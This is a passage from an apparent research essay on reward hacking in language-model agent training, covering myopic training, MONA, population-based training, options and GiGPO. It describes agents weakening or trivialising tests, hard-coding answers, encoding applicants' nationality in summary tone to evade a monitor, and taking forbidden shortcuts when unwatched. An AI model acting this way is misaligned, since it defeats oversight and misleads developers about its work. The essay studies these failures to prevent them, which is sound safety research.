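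Ordinary language-model training can give a model reason to look beyond the next token, even if each token prediction is called a separate episode. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reuses its internal calculations when it predicts later tokens, so training also rewards calculations that help with those later predictions.

For a coding agent, the doubtful case arises when the developer forgets to reset the disk between exercises. If the agent weakens the tests in one exercise and the next exercise uses the same folder, the hack raises a reward that falls after the boundary. Carlsmith discusses a similar case in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. Basic policy-gradient methods learn to take the 1. Carlsmith is unsure why this must be so, since an agent that receives the 10 does better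 than expected, and training might then reinforce the giving that produced it.

On average, this does not happen. The gift arrives before the agent acts, and its size does not depend on what the agent does next, so, like a baseline, it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Taking the 1 earns one unit more on both good and bad days. For the same reason, tests that the agent weakened yesterday raise its reward today but do not reinforce yesterday's decision to weaken them.

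Short episodes still don't guarantee short-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and might score just as well. Training would not directly push it to care about what happens after ten minutes, but would not prevent it either.

An early reward can also depend on predictions of later consequences. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who rewards an action immediately, based on a forecast of its effects. He excludes such forecasts from his definition of the incentivised episode, but warns that rewarding actions this way could produce long-term planners even when episodes are short.

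Shortening the reward horizon is not enough to remove the incentive to hack if each turn's score is itself a forecast of the proxy. Suppose the score comes from a critic that has learned to predict whether the tests will eventually pass. Once the agent has weakened the tests, an accurate critic predicts 1, compared with 0.2 for honest work. The hack therefore gains 0.8 in the first turn, which exceeds the 0.1 deduction, so the agent benefits from it even at γ = 0. A person forecasting whether the calendar will work would not give the agent this credit for weakening the tests. MONA uses this idea by combining myopic training with an overseer's judgement of what will help later.

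### Outer loops that restore the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether myopic training prevents a learner from investing in future reward. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would raise performance but the learner does not learn it. They worried that a small change to the training method could reveal such an incentive even if the rewards stayed the same.

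The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. By defecting, the agent gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because the designers wanted an agent that ignores its influence on later rounds. An agent that accepts a small penalty now to weaken the tests it will face later is, like the cooperating agent, giving up immediate reward to get more in the future.

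A basic policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 passed the test and almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a widely used method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although no individual update credited an action with reward from later rounds. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

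A longer reward span in the outer loop explains only part of this. Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every round and used only that round's reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to start from a better position, which is why selection copies it. When Krueger and colleagues used a policy gradient as the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared only if that loop added up rewards over more than one round.

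Setting γ to zero doesn't make every algorithm myopic, even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, three of five runs ended with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because such an agent mostly repeats its last move, its estimate for cooperation comes largely from rounds that followed earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher.

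As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation close to the level of the basic learner, though it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate but also produced larger changes in who used the service and what interested them. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that only fairly capable learners found the incentive.

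These learners were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable parameter. But language-model developers also run outer loops when they train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best results. Suppose they train with γ = 0 on the two-turn exercise but select on the total score for both turns. A version that weakens the tests 5% of the time averages 0.235, and one that does so 10% of the time averages 0.27. An automated evaluation could feasibly run each version about 1,200 times, which would be enough to make that difference twice its standard error.

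Carlsmith argues that such outer loops may be much weaker than gradient descent, and that researchers' choices between algorithms are weak enough to ignore. This is plausible when a developer compares a handful of versions once, but less reassuring when selection is frequent and copies parameters, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers can avoid the problem by selecting on a measure the hack cannot raise, such as tests the agent never had access to.

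### Options reduce decisions but leave the best behaviour unchanged

Developers can also reduce the decision count by grouping actions into larger units, so that an agent decides to "repair the date parser" and does not have to choose each command separately. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give a general treatment of such units, which they call options. An option has three parts:

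- an initiation set, which lists the states in which the agent may start it;
- an internal policy, which chooses actions while it runs;
- a termination rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. It is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. For a coding agent, the option "repair the failing function" might be available whenever a test fails and stop when the test passes or after ten commands. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

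An agent that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, which means that its choices can take different amounts of time. If an option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over o of the average of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward collected during the best option plus the discounted value of the state in which the option ends. The exponent k on the discount factor counts the steps inside the option, so grouping ten commands into one decision does not change how much later rewards are discounted.

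In the two-turn example, one option could weaken the tests and then submit, and another could attempt an honest repair and then submit. The agent would then make one decision instead of two. The first option is worth −0.1 + γ and the second 0.2γ, so the hack is worth more when γ exceeds 0.125, as before. Sutton and colleagues note that adding options to the ordinary actions does not affect the optimal values, since an agent can ultimately do just as well with ordinary actions, so the behaviour that earned the most under the proxy reward still does.

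Restricting an agent to options, without single actions, can change the best behaviour available to it. Sutton and colleagues show this in a grid of four connected rooms, where each option takes the agent to a doorway. When the goal was a doorway, a planner using these options found a complete route after two rounds of planning, while a planner using single moves extended its knowledge by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could never fully solve the task. A developer could similarly give a coding agent only options that never write to the test folder, so that it couldn't weaken the tests. But the protection comes from removing write access, which the developer could also do for an agent that chooses every command.

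Options can make a complicated hack easier to find. Sutton and colleagues show how to join two options into one that runs them in sequence, so an agent could treat "open the test file, loosen the comparison, save it and run the tests" as a single choice. If an inexperienced agent has a 10% chance of picking each of the four commands at the right moment, it completes the sequence about once in 10,000 attempts. If the whole sequence is one of ten options, an agent that picks at random chooses it about one time in ten. Options can also make honest sequences easier to find. In the four-room experiments, agents with options reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode.

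Letting an agent abandon an option partway through does not help either. Sutton and colleagues propose interrupting an option when switching to another has a higher value. But an agent halfway through weakening the tests would continue, because carrying on has the highest value under the proxy reward.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy sets subgoals for a low-level policy. If developers train the low-level policy on a separate reward for reaching each subgoal, that reward is another proxy. Suppose the final grader uses hidden tests, but the low-level policy earns its reward when the visible tests pass. The low-level policy then has an incentive to weaken the visible tests, even though this doesn't raise the final score. The high-level policy may learn to avoid subgoals that lead to failure, but that doesn't correct the low-level reward.

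Subgoals also shorten the reward span of the low-level policy, so it gets no credit for tampering that increases reward only under a later subgoal. A hierarchy can therefore remove some slow hacks while adding fast ones, and the definitions alone do not determine which effect is larger.

The latent-reasoning proposal, like options, treats everything between two commands as part of a single choice. Unlike a hierarchy, it sets no subgoal rewards, so it neither adds these fast hacks nor removes the slow ones.

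### Gains in performance from shorter horizons

Shortening a horizon can greatly improve performance, so developers have a reason to do it regardless of its effect on reward hacking. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots on fixed datasets of up to a billion recorded steps. Several standard methods stopped improving well short of success, even with larger networks.

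Park and colleagues blame two difficulties. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from their own estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate. An n-step return reduces this by adding up n actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. A long task also requires a complicated policy, because the right immediate movement depends on a distant goal. A hierarchical policy simplifies this by first choosing an intermediate state to aim for. Their method, SHARSA, combines both remedies. With a billion steps of data, the success rates were as follows.

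| Method | What it shortens | Light puzzle, 4 × 5 | Light puzzle, 4 × 6 | Moving eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, a standard method | Nothing | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | Chain of value estimates | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Hierarchical imitation | Distance to the policy's next target | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| SHARSA | Both | 96% | 71% | 21% |

The benefit depends on the task. A simulated humanoid reached its goal in a giant maze 82% of the time with n-step returns alone, compared with 48% with SHARSA.

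A simpler experiment shows why we can infer little about hacking from such gains. The agent had to learn a combination lock of up to 4,096 stages, each with two buttons, and a wrong press sent it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, an algorithm that looked one step ahead got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead, and its value estimates were much less accurate. But the optimal values were the same for both, so looking further ahead would not reduce the reward from a hack. An n-step return leaves decision count, reward span and task length unchanged, and shortens only the chain of estimates through which the algorithm learns about distant rewards.

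Park and colleagues measured success at reaching specified goals, not reward hacking, and their simulated tasks leave little room for the two to differ. SHARSA could still go wrong in this way when it chooses among several generated subgoals, because it picks the one with the highest score from a learned value function, and that score may be too high. The candidates come from a model that imitates the recorded data, so they should seldom be very strange.

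*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the reward span for a language model. The model reasons about a mathematics problem for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of up to about 2,000, discards the original reasoning and starts another turn from the summary. During training, each turn is rewarded for whether its final answer is correct, and no credit passes between turns. Wu and colleagues describe the approach as myopic. Limiting the reward span to one turn also reduces the decision count in each update compared with training on the whole chain, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

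On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 40% to nearly 70% when it could use 512,000 tokens at test time. Much of this gain came from letting the model work from summaries, which required no training. With a budget of 192,000 tokens, summaries alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.8% to 56.7%, and myopic training raised it further to 66.3%. A model trained in the standard way on single stretches of up to 32,000 tokens reached 60.2% with the same summary procedure. The short reward span therefore did not prevent long reasoning and seems to have helped.

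Wu and colleagues compare eight attempts that start from the same summary. A good summary improves all eight, so the turn that produced it earns no credit for it. A model therefore could not learn to plant something in a summary to fool the grader in a later turn, which prevents this form of reward hacking. However, a turn that explores a promising idea without reaching an answer also gets no reward, even if the next turn succeeds because of it. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, but expect little harm as long as each turn makes some progress towards the solution.

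The method does nothing to prevent a hack that works within a single turn. A wrong answer that the grader accepts would earn the full reward in every turn. In these experiments, the grader compared the model's final answer with a known correct one, which is hard to game. The main results cover accuracy but not hacking.

*QED-Nano* (2026) applies the same method to writing mathematical proofs. Training was more stable and converged faster than with standard reinforcement learning, although the two resulting models performed about equally well when limited to one turn of reasoning. A written proof has no final answer to check, so its grader has to judge the whole argument. That leaves more room for gaming within a turn, which a short reward span does not prevent.

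## Experiments that limit how far back reward can reach

The most direct experiments on how far back reward reaches come from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained some language models on two-turn tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with myopic training, in which each turn's reward reinforced only that turn. The tasks, rewards and token sampling were the same, so the comparison changes how far back reward reaches but not the number of decisions or the length of the task.

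MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. For example, an agent might weaken the tests in turn 3 so that a bad repair passes in turn 20. MONA is not designed to stop single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected answer in the last command.

### Approval in place of later rewards

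Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action in turn i so as to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Fully myopic training keeps only rᵢ, which removes the incentive for honest preparation as well as for slow hacks. MONA therefore adds a second term and maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model, another language model or a hand-written rule, but the estimate must not depend on what happens after the action.

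The software runs whole episodes, cuts each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies the usual policy-gradient update. Every token in turn 3 gets credit for r₃ + A₃, and nothing that happens in turn 17 changes this.

In the simplest two-turn example, where weakening the tests carried no penalty, ordinary training gave the hack's logit a gradient of +0.038. Suppose an overseer gives honest work an approval of 0.2, which is its real chance of success, and gives weakening the tests 0 because the edit seems pointless. The hack is now worth 0.2 less than honest work in the first turn, so the gradient is 0.05 × 0.95 × (−0.2), or about −0.0095, and training makes the hack rarer. The overseer only has to find the edit less useful than honest work, even if it doesn't recognise the edit as cheating.

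Farquhar and colleagues also prove which parts of a task an agent has an incentive to control. They draw the task as a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable in the diagram if its action can affect that variable and, through it, a reward that counts for that action. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

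### Coding against self-written tests

In the first task, the agent writes ten unit tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. This imitates cases where developers can't check the work themselves and rely partly on the agent's own account of what a correct solution must do.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It already coded well, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. A separate copy of the model graded the tests the agent wrote from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

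Agents could hack the reward by writing tests that were correct but trivial. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score, so an agent with the full reward span could lose 0.3 on its test score and still increase its total reward if its program scored more than 0.03 higher.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to hack the reward. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. It later switched to programs that returned a constant. The agent trained with MONA called Python's sorting function instead.

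Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the measured reward but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back. The paper gives these results as training curves, without final percentages.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) asked why MONA works here, since ten trivial but correct tests should get full marks in the first turn and a myopic agent would have no reason to avoid them. Lindner, one of the researchers, agreed that grading exactly for correctness would not push the agent toward or away from trivial tests. He thought the grader probably also slightly preferred more thorough tests, and said they had not run the experiment with correctness alone. A preference for thoroughness is plausible because the grader's instructions describe the final score as a measure of the test suite's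 overall quality and effectiveness.

The objection limits what the result can show. The agent still learned the hack under ordinary training with the same grader, so the shorter reward span did remove the pressure towards trivial tests. But any push towards good tests came from the grader. In the two-turn example, the shorter span reduces the gradient towards easy tests to zero, and a grader that prefers good tests makes it negative. If the grader had no preference, an agent that already preferred easy tests might have kept writing them.

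### Loan decisions with hidden information

The second task is to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A frozen copy of the model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 point for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. This monitor is also a grader, since its score affects training. The decision receives +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

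The researchers built the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, which makes nationality a perfect predictor of the label. Cash flow, which the agent may use, gives the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The hack is to include nationality in the summary in a form that the monitor doesn't detect.

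Over five runs, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained agent scored well above that. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the ordinary agent's score near-perfect. Both agents kept the monitor's average deduction below 0.002. To test whether the decisions depended on nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

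The ordinary agent hid the information in the tone of its summaries. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that the loan was relatively small compared with her income. When it described her as English, the agent emphasized how little money she had left and wrote that the loan was still significant.

An accident suggests that the agent would have hidden the information even without the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers had mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The team's update, *MONA three month later*, reports almost the same results as with the penalty. The agent still left nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality,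 so it tried encoding it in the tone first. The hack therefore required a reward that reached back from the decision to the summary, but not the monitor's penalty.

In the updated paper, Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the agent was coordinating its two turns. They gave its summaries to a frozen model with no training on the task. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did almost as well with them as the agent did, so the agent was exploiting the way any reader responds to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent became better than the frozen model at reading its own summaries. The researchers call the early version a single-step hack because it needs little coordination. But its payoff still arrived one turn after the summary, so MONA gave it no credit, just as it would give none to a hack that relied on a private code.

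Filan suggested another way the hack could persist. Small differences in a summary's wording might accidentally reveal nationality, and even a MONA agent gets more reward in its second turn if it learns to read them. Lindner thought this could happen with stronger training, especially because the secret is a single bit. Information that takes more bits to encode should be harder to leak by chance.

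### The camera gridworld

The third task has no language model. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes into a hole. Its designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per move, so it can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

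Episodes last up to 50 moves, so the researchers could test intermediate reward spans. They used value iteration to compute the agent's policy exactly for every span from 1 move to 50. To set the approval, they computed a policy that does the task as intended and rated each move by how well that policy could continue from there. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the well-behaved policy would not exploit the blocked camera.

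With a span of one move, the agent always did the intended task. As the span grew, the hack appeared first from starting positions where it took few moves, and eventually from all of them. The agent switched to the hack when the span was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer spans were safe.

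Random errors in the overseer's approval raised the lower end of the safe range. An agent that looked only one move ahead often failed at the task, but looking somewhat further ahead made up for the errors. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt. He told Filan that the safe range was still fairly wide, something like 5 to 15 moves.

The paper also tests short spans without approval. The agent needed a longer span to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. This separates the roles of the method's two parts, with the short span preventing the hack and the approval making a short-sighted agent competent.

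Approval can also change which behaviours the agent tries, so the researchers started one set of runs from a policy that always hacked and trained it with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, so it does more than steer an untrained agent away from the hack.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms the contrast between ordinary training and MONA for the PPO version, using data the DeepMind team had released rather than a new run of the same length. Ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of episodes and doing the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in 0.0% and did the intended task in 99.9%.

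### Approval that depends on outcomes

These results depend on how the overseer determines approval. One method that seems sensible is to let a frozen model finish the task after each of the agent's actions and use the final score as the approval. The agent then can't coordinate with its later self, because the frozen model takes over.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, and the hack returned. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary because the frozen model responded to the tone. Training still formally limited the reward span to one step, but the approval brought the later reward into the earlier turn.

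They describe a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| What the overseer does after each action | Multi-step hack that can still pay |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | One whose preparation looks useful to the overseer anyway |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The same |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | One that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't recognise |
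| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | One that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Any that ordinary training would reward |

The team's advice about prediction markets, where people bet on future events, became stricter. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah listed a prediction market as an acceptable source of approval. *MONA three month later* rules out highly accurate simulators of the future and names a prediction market as an example. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

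Giving the overseer better foresight does not always make the agent safer. An overseer who can't see that an action will lead to a high reward gives it no credit, and one who sees the whole scheme rejects it. Filan pointed out that the danger arises between these extremes, when the overseer can predict the good result but not the bad way the agent will get it. His example was an agent that hands its work to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer may correctly expect this to meet the target but have no idea how. Lindner thought such cases less likely than either extreme but had no general solution.

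Heath tested approval that came from a learned model instead of an ideal policy. In the camera gridworld, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run there was no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Most settings had only one run. The approval score also subtracts predicted hacking, so someone must be able to label hacks in the training data, whereas MONA's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't need to detect them. Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, so we don't know how steadily hacking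 increases towards the bottom of the table.

### Where one step ends

MONA prevents only hacks that span more than one step, so what it prevents depends on how the developer defines a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so each turn in the calendar exercise is a step. If the agent weakens the tests in turn 3 and benefits in turn 20, MONA gives turn 3 no credit for the benefit. If the developer instead treats all 20 turns as a single step, the same behaviour earns full credit. Even with one step per turn, an agent could fit a hack into a single step by writing a script that loosens a test and runs it in the same command.

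In the coding task, agents sometimes hacked the reward within a single step by writing a program with a separate case for each test input, which passed every test without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty on long programs. The same penalty probably made trivial tests more attractive to the ordinary agent, since they allow a shorter program.

Chatbots can learn some reward hacks without a long reward span, so shortening the span would not remove them. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of single replies, a method the DeepMind team regards as close to MONA, and these chatbots still learn to flatter their users. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single turns with training on whole conversations. In whole-conversation training, the reward model's score kept rising while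 performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then fell. Single-turn training produced similar curves and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

An agent can also influence the overseer within a step. *MONA* lets developers ask the agent to explain why its action is a good idea, but warns that this can make single-step hacking more likely. As a partial remedy, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes asking for feedback on a separately sampled action instead of the one the agent takes. An action that corrupts the feedback then doesn't receive the resulting approval.

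The team argues that single-step hacks are acceptable because they are usually easier to notice and less harmful than multi-step ones. A single step gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation and less opportunity to reach a situation that nobody understands. This practical judgement becomes less convincing as steps get larger, because a capable agent can do a lot of damage with one command.

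Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. He suggested that a research agent might work for an hour, instead of a day, before someone evaluates its approach. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the team thought single mouse clicks would be too small a step for a computer-using agent, and suggested steps of perhaps 100 such actions. The right step size depends on the length of the shortest serious hack, which nobody knows outside a gridworld.

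Lengthening the reward span to several steps can also lead to plans that extend beyond that span. Suppose each turn gets credit for rewards up to two turns ahead. The agent learns to use turn 18 to prepare for turn 20, and it can then gain by using turn 16 to help with turn 18, even though the reward in turn 20 is outside turn 16's window. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such interactions are hard to predict, though probably less dangerous than training on the full return.

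### What short-sighted training costs

If the approval in MONA equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent learns an optimal policy, so MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval comes from a less skilled expert, the agent should still do at least as well as that expert, because it picks the best action at each step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results for perfect optimisation. They describe MONA as one step of improvement on the expert, whereas imitation provides none.

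In practice, the agent will miss plans that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example too pessimistic, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program using a good amateur's judgement of each position as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. That would show how much an agent can gain from people being better at judging moves than at finding them.

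Poor approval from the overseer could also harm ordinary work in ways the experiments hardly test. The MONA agent got no credit for writing a loan summary that would help it decide later. It still did well, probably because the applications were short enough for it to repeat nearly all the relevant facts. Lindner expected it to do worse with long applications and a limit on summary length, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary was complete.

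A longer span doesn't always help, either. In an example from the paper, the agent chooses between two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and gets 91 in total. An agent that counts two rewards takes the second path and gets −91. By the same logic, a short-sighted agent can end up in a multi-step hack by chance if the first step looks good. The team found no general proof that MONA prevents this, and argues only that finding a hack by luck is much less likely than finding it by optimisation.

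The language-model experiments also have only two turns, and the researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to observe. They tried more realistic settings but could not get ordinary multi-step training to work well in them. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents learned to bid honestly under both methods, so MONA had no multi-step hack to prevent.

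In early 2025, the team did not recommend MONA for existing systems, and one member wrote that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. That assessment is out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that modern agents often cheat by hard-coding answers to tests or exploiting the tests themselves. Reward hacking is therefore a more pressing problem, but MONA won't necessarily help, since hard-coding can take a single step.

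### Combining a short reward span with latent reasoning

MONA and differentiable reasoning change different parts of the gradient. MONA replaces the return from the rest of the episode, which normally multiplies each score, with the current step's reward and approval, so it shortens the reward span. Differentiable reasoning, as proposed in the LessWrong post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, removes the scores of the reasoning tokens, so it lowers the decision count. MONA's success is therefore not evidence that differentiable reasoning would reduce hacking.

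Nothing in the mathematics prevents a developer from using both. The gradient would be

average of [ Σᵢ (rᵢ + Aᵢ − bᵢ) × Σ d/dθ log π(a | h) ]

where the inner sum covers only the commands in turn i. The calendar exercise would then have 600 decisions and, at first sight, a reward span of one turn. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

The derivative d/dθ could again lengthen the span over which reward acts if the agent keeps its latent vectors from one turn to the next. A command in turn 17 would then depend on vectors from turn 3, so backpropagation through time would use the reward in turn 17 to train the thoughts in turn 3. This would not reward the agent for weakening a test file, because no derivative passes through the file system, but it would reward the agent for passing hidden information to itself. For example, if the loan agent's summary were a set of vectors, the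 reward for the decision would directly train the agent to encode nationality in the summary.

To keep the span at one turn, the developer would have to stop the derivatives at each step boundary. This would also have a practical benefit, because it shortens the chains that make gradients explode or vanish. A text agent has a weaker form of the problem, since derivatives can pass through the calculations a transformer reuses from earlier text but not through the sampled words.

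The overseer's job might become harder, because someone who judges a command without readable reasoning has less information. The agent could also write an explanation, but it could game that too. Less noisy gradients would also speed up the learning of whatever the immediate reward and the approval favour, including both honest work and hacks that fit within a single step.

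## Experiments that divide credit more finely in text-based training

If imprecise credit is a major cause of reward hacking, any method that makes credit more precise should reduce hacking, whether or not the reasoning is differentiable. Several research groups have built such methods for models that reason in ordinary text. Most of these methods keep decision count, reward span and task length the same and change only how the software divides a reward among the choices that the reward covers.

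### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Basic GRPO compares only whole attempts. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a second comparison between individual turns. Their algorithm, GiGPO, has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and each attempt gets its usual GRPO advantage, A_episode.
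2. The software searches the attempts for states that occur more than once, such as the same web page, and collects the actions that the agent took from each.
3. For each of these actions, it adds up the rewards that followed, discounted by how many turns later they arrived.
4. It subtracts the average for that state, and in one version also divides by the standard deviation, to get A_step.
5. The update gives every token in the turn the advantage A_episode + ω × A_step, where the weight ω was 1 in the experiments.

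Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item in a list of search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page of results and never finds the product. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent buys the right item one turn after opening it. The three actions from the results page then have returns of 0.95 for the right item, 0.86 for the wrong item and 0 for the next page. The average is 0.60, so A_step is +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. GRPO would give the first two actions the same advantage, because they belong to the same successful attempt.

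GiGPO raised the success rate in WebShop from 56.8% to 67.4% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 66.1% to 75.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that can take 50 turns, it raised success from 72.8% to 86.1% with the smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.2% with the larger. The extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training step. The method depends on states recurring, and more than 65% of states did in ALFWorld. If no states recur, the method is equivalent to GRPO.

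GiGPO separates useful turns from useless ones, but every token within a turn, including the reasoning, still shares one advantage. Latent reasoning would make credit more precise within a turn by allowing backpropagation through the thoughts behind each command.

In the calendar exercise, GiGPO could favour the hack more strongly than GRPO. Suppose several attempts reach the same state, where one test fails. One attempt deletes the test and passes a turn later, for a return of 0.95. Another repairs the code and passes after five turns, for a return of 0.77. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, while GiGPO ranks the deletion above the repair because its reward arrives sooner.

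### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compared GRPO and GiGPO on tasks that can reveal reward hacking. They made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. The agent sees a grid of characters and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Its prompt identifies the agent's symbol but not the goal or the dangers. Each environment has an observed reward, used as the proxy reward in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want.

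They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the environments, using GRPO with groups of four attempts.

| Environment | What the designers want | What the trained agents usually did | Observed reward matches hidden reward? | Effect of GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut, watched or not | Took the shortcut | No | None |
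| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Moved back and forth over one arrow tile | No | Not tested |
| Island Navigation | Reach the goal and stay out of the water | Walked into the water | Yes | None |
| Distributional Shift | Reach the goal after the lava has moved | Reached the goal | Yes | Not tested |

In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always penalizes it. Before training, all four models scored around −50 or lower on both rewards. Training raised the observed reward sharply in the two smallest models, but their hidden reward ended near zero. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 40 and 25, although those runs stopped before training had fully converged.

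Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. The models can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settle on the first strategy that works and never sample the safe one. GiGPO can't reinforce an action that appears in none of the attempts. Its training curves followed the same pattern as GRPO's in both environments where Çağatan and Zhao tested it.

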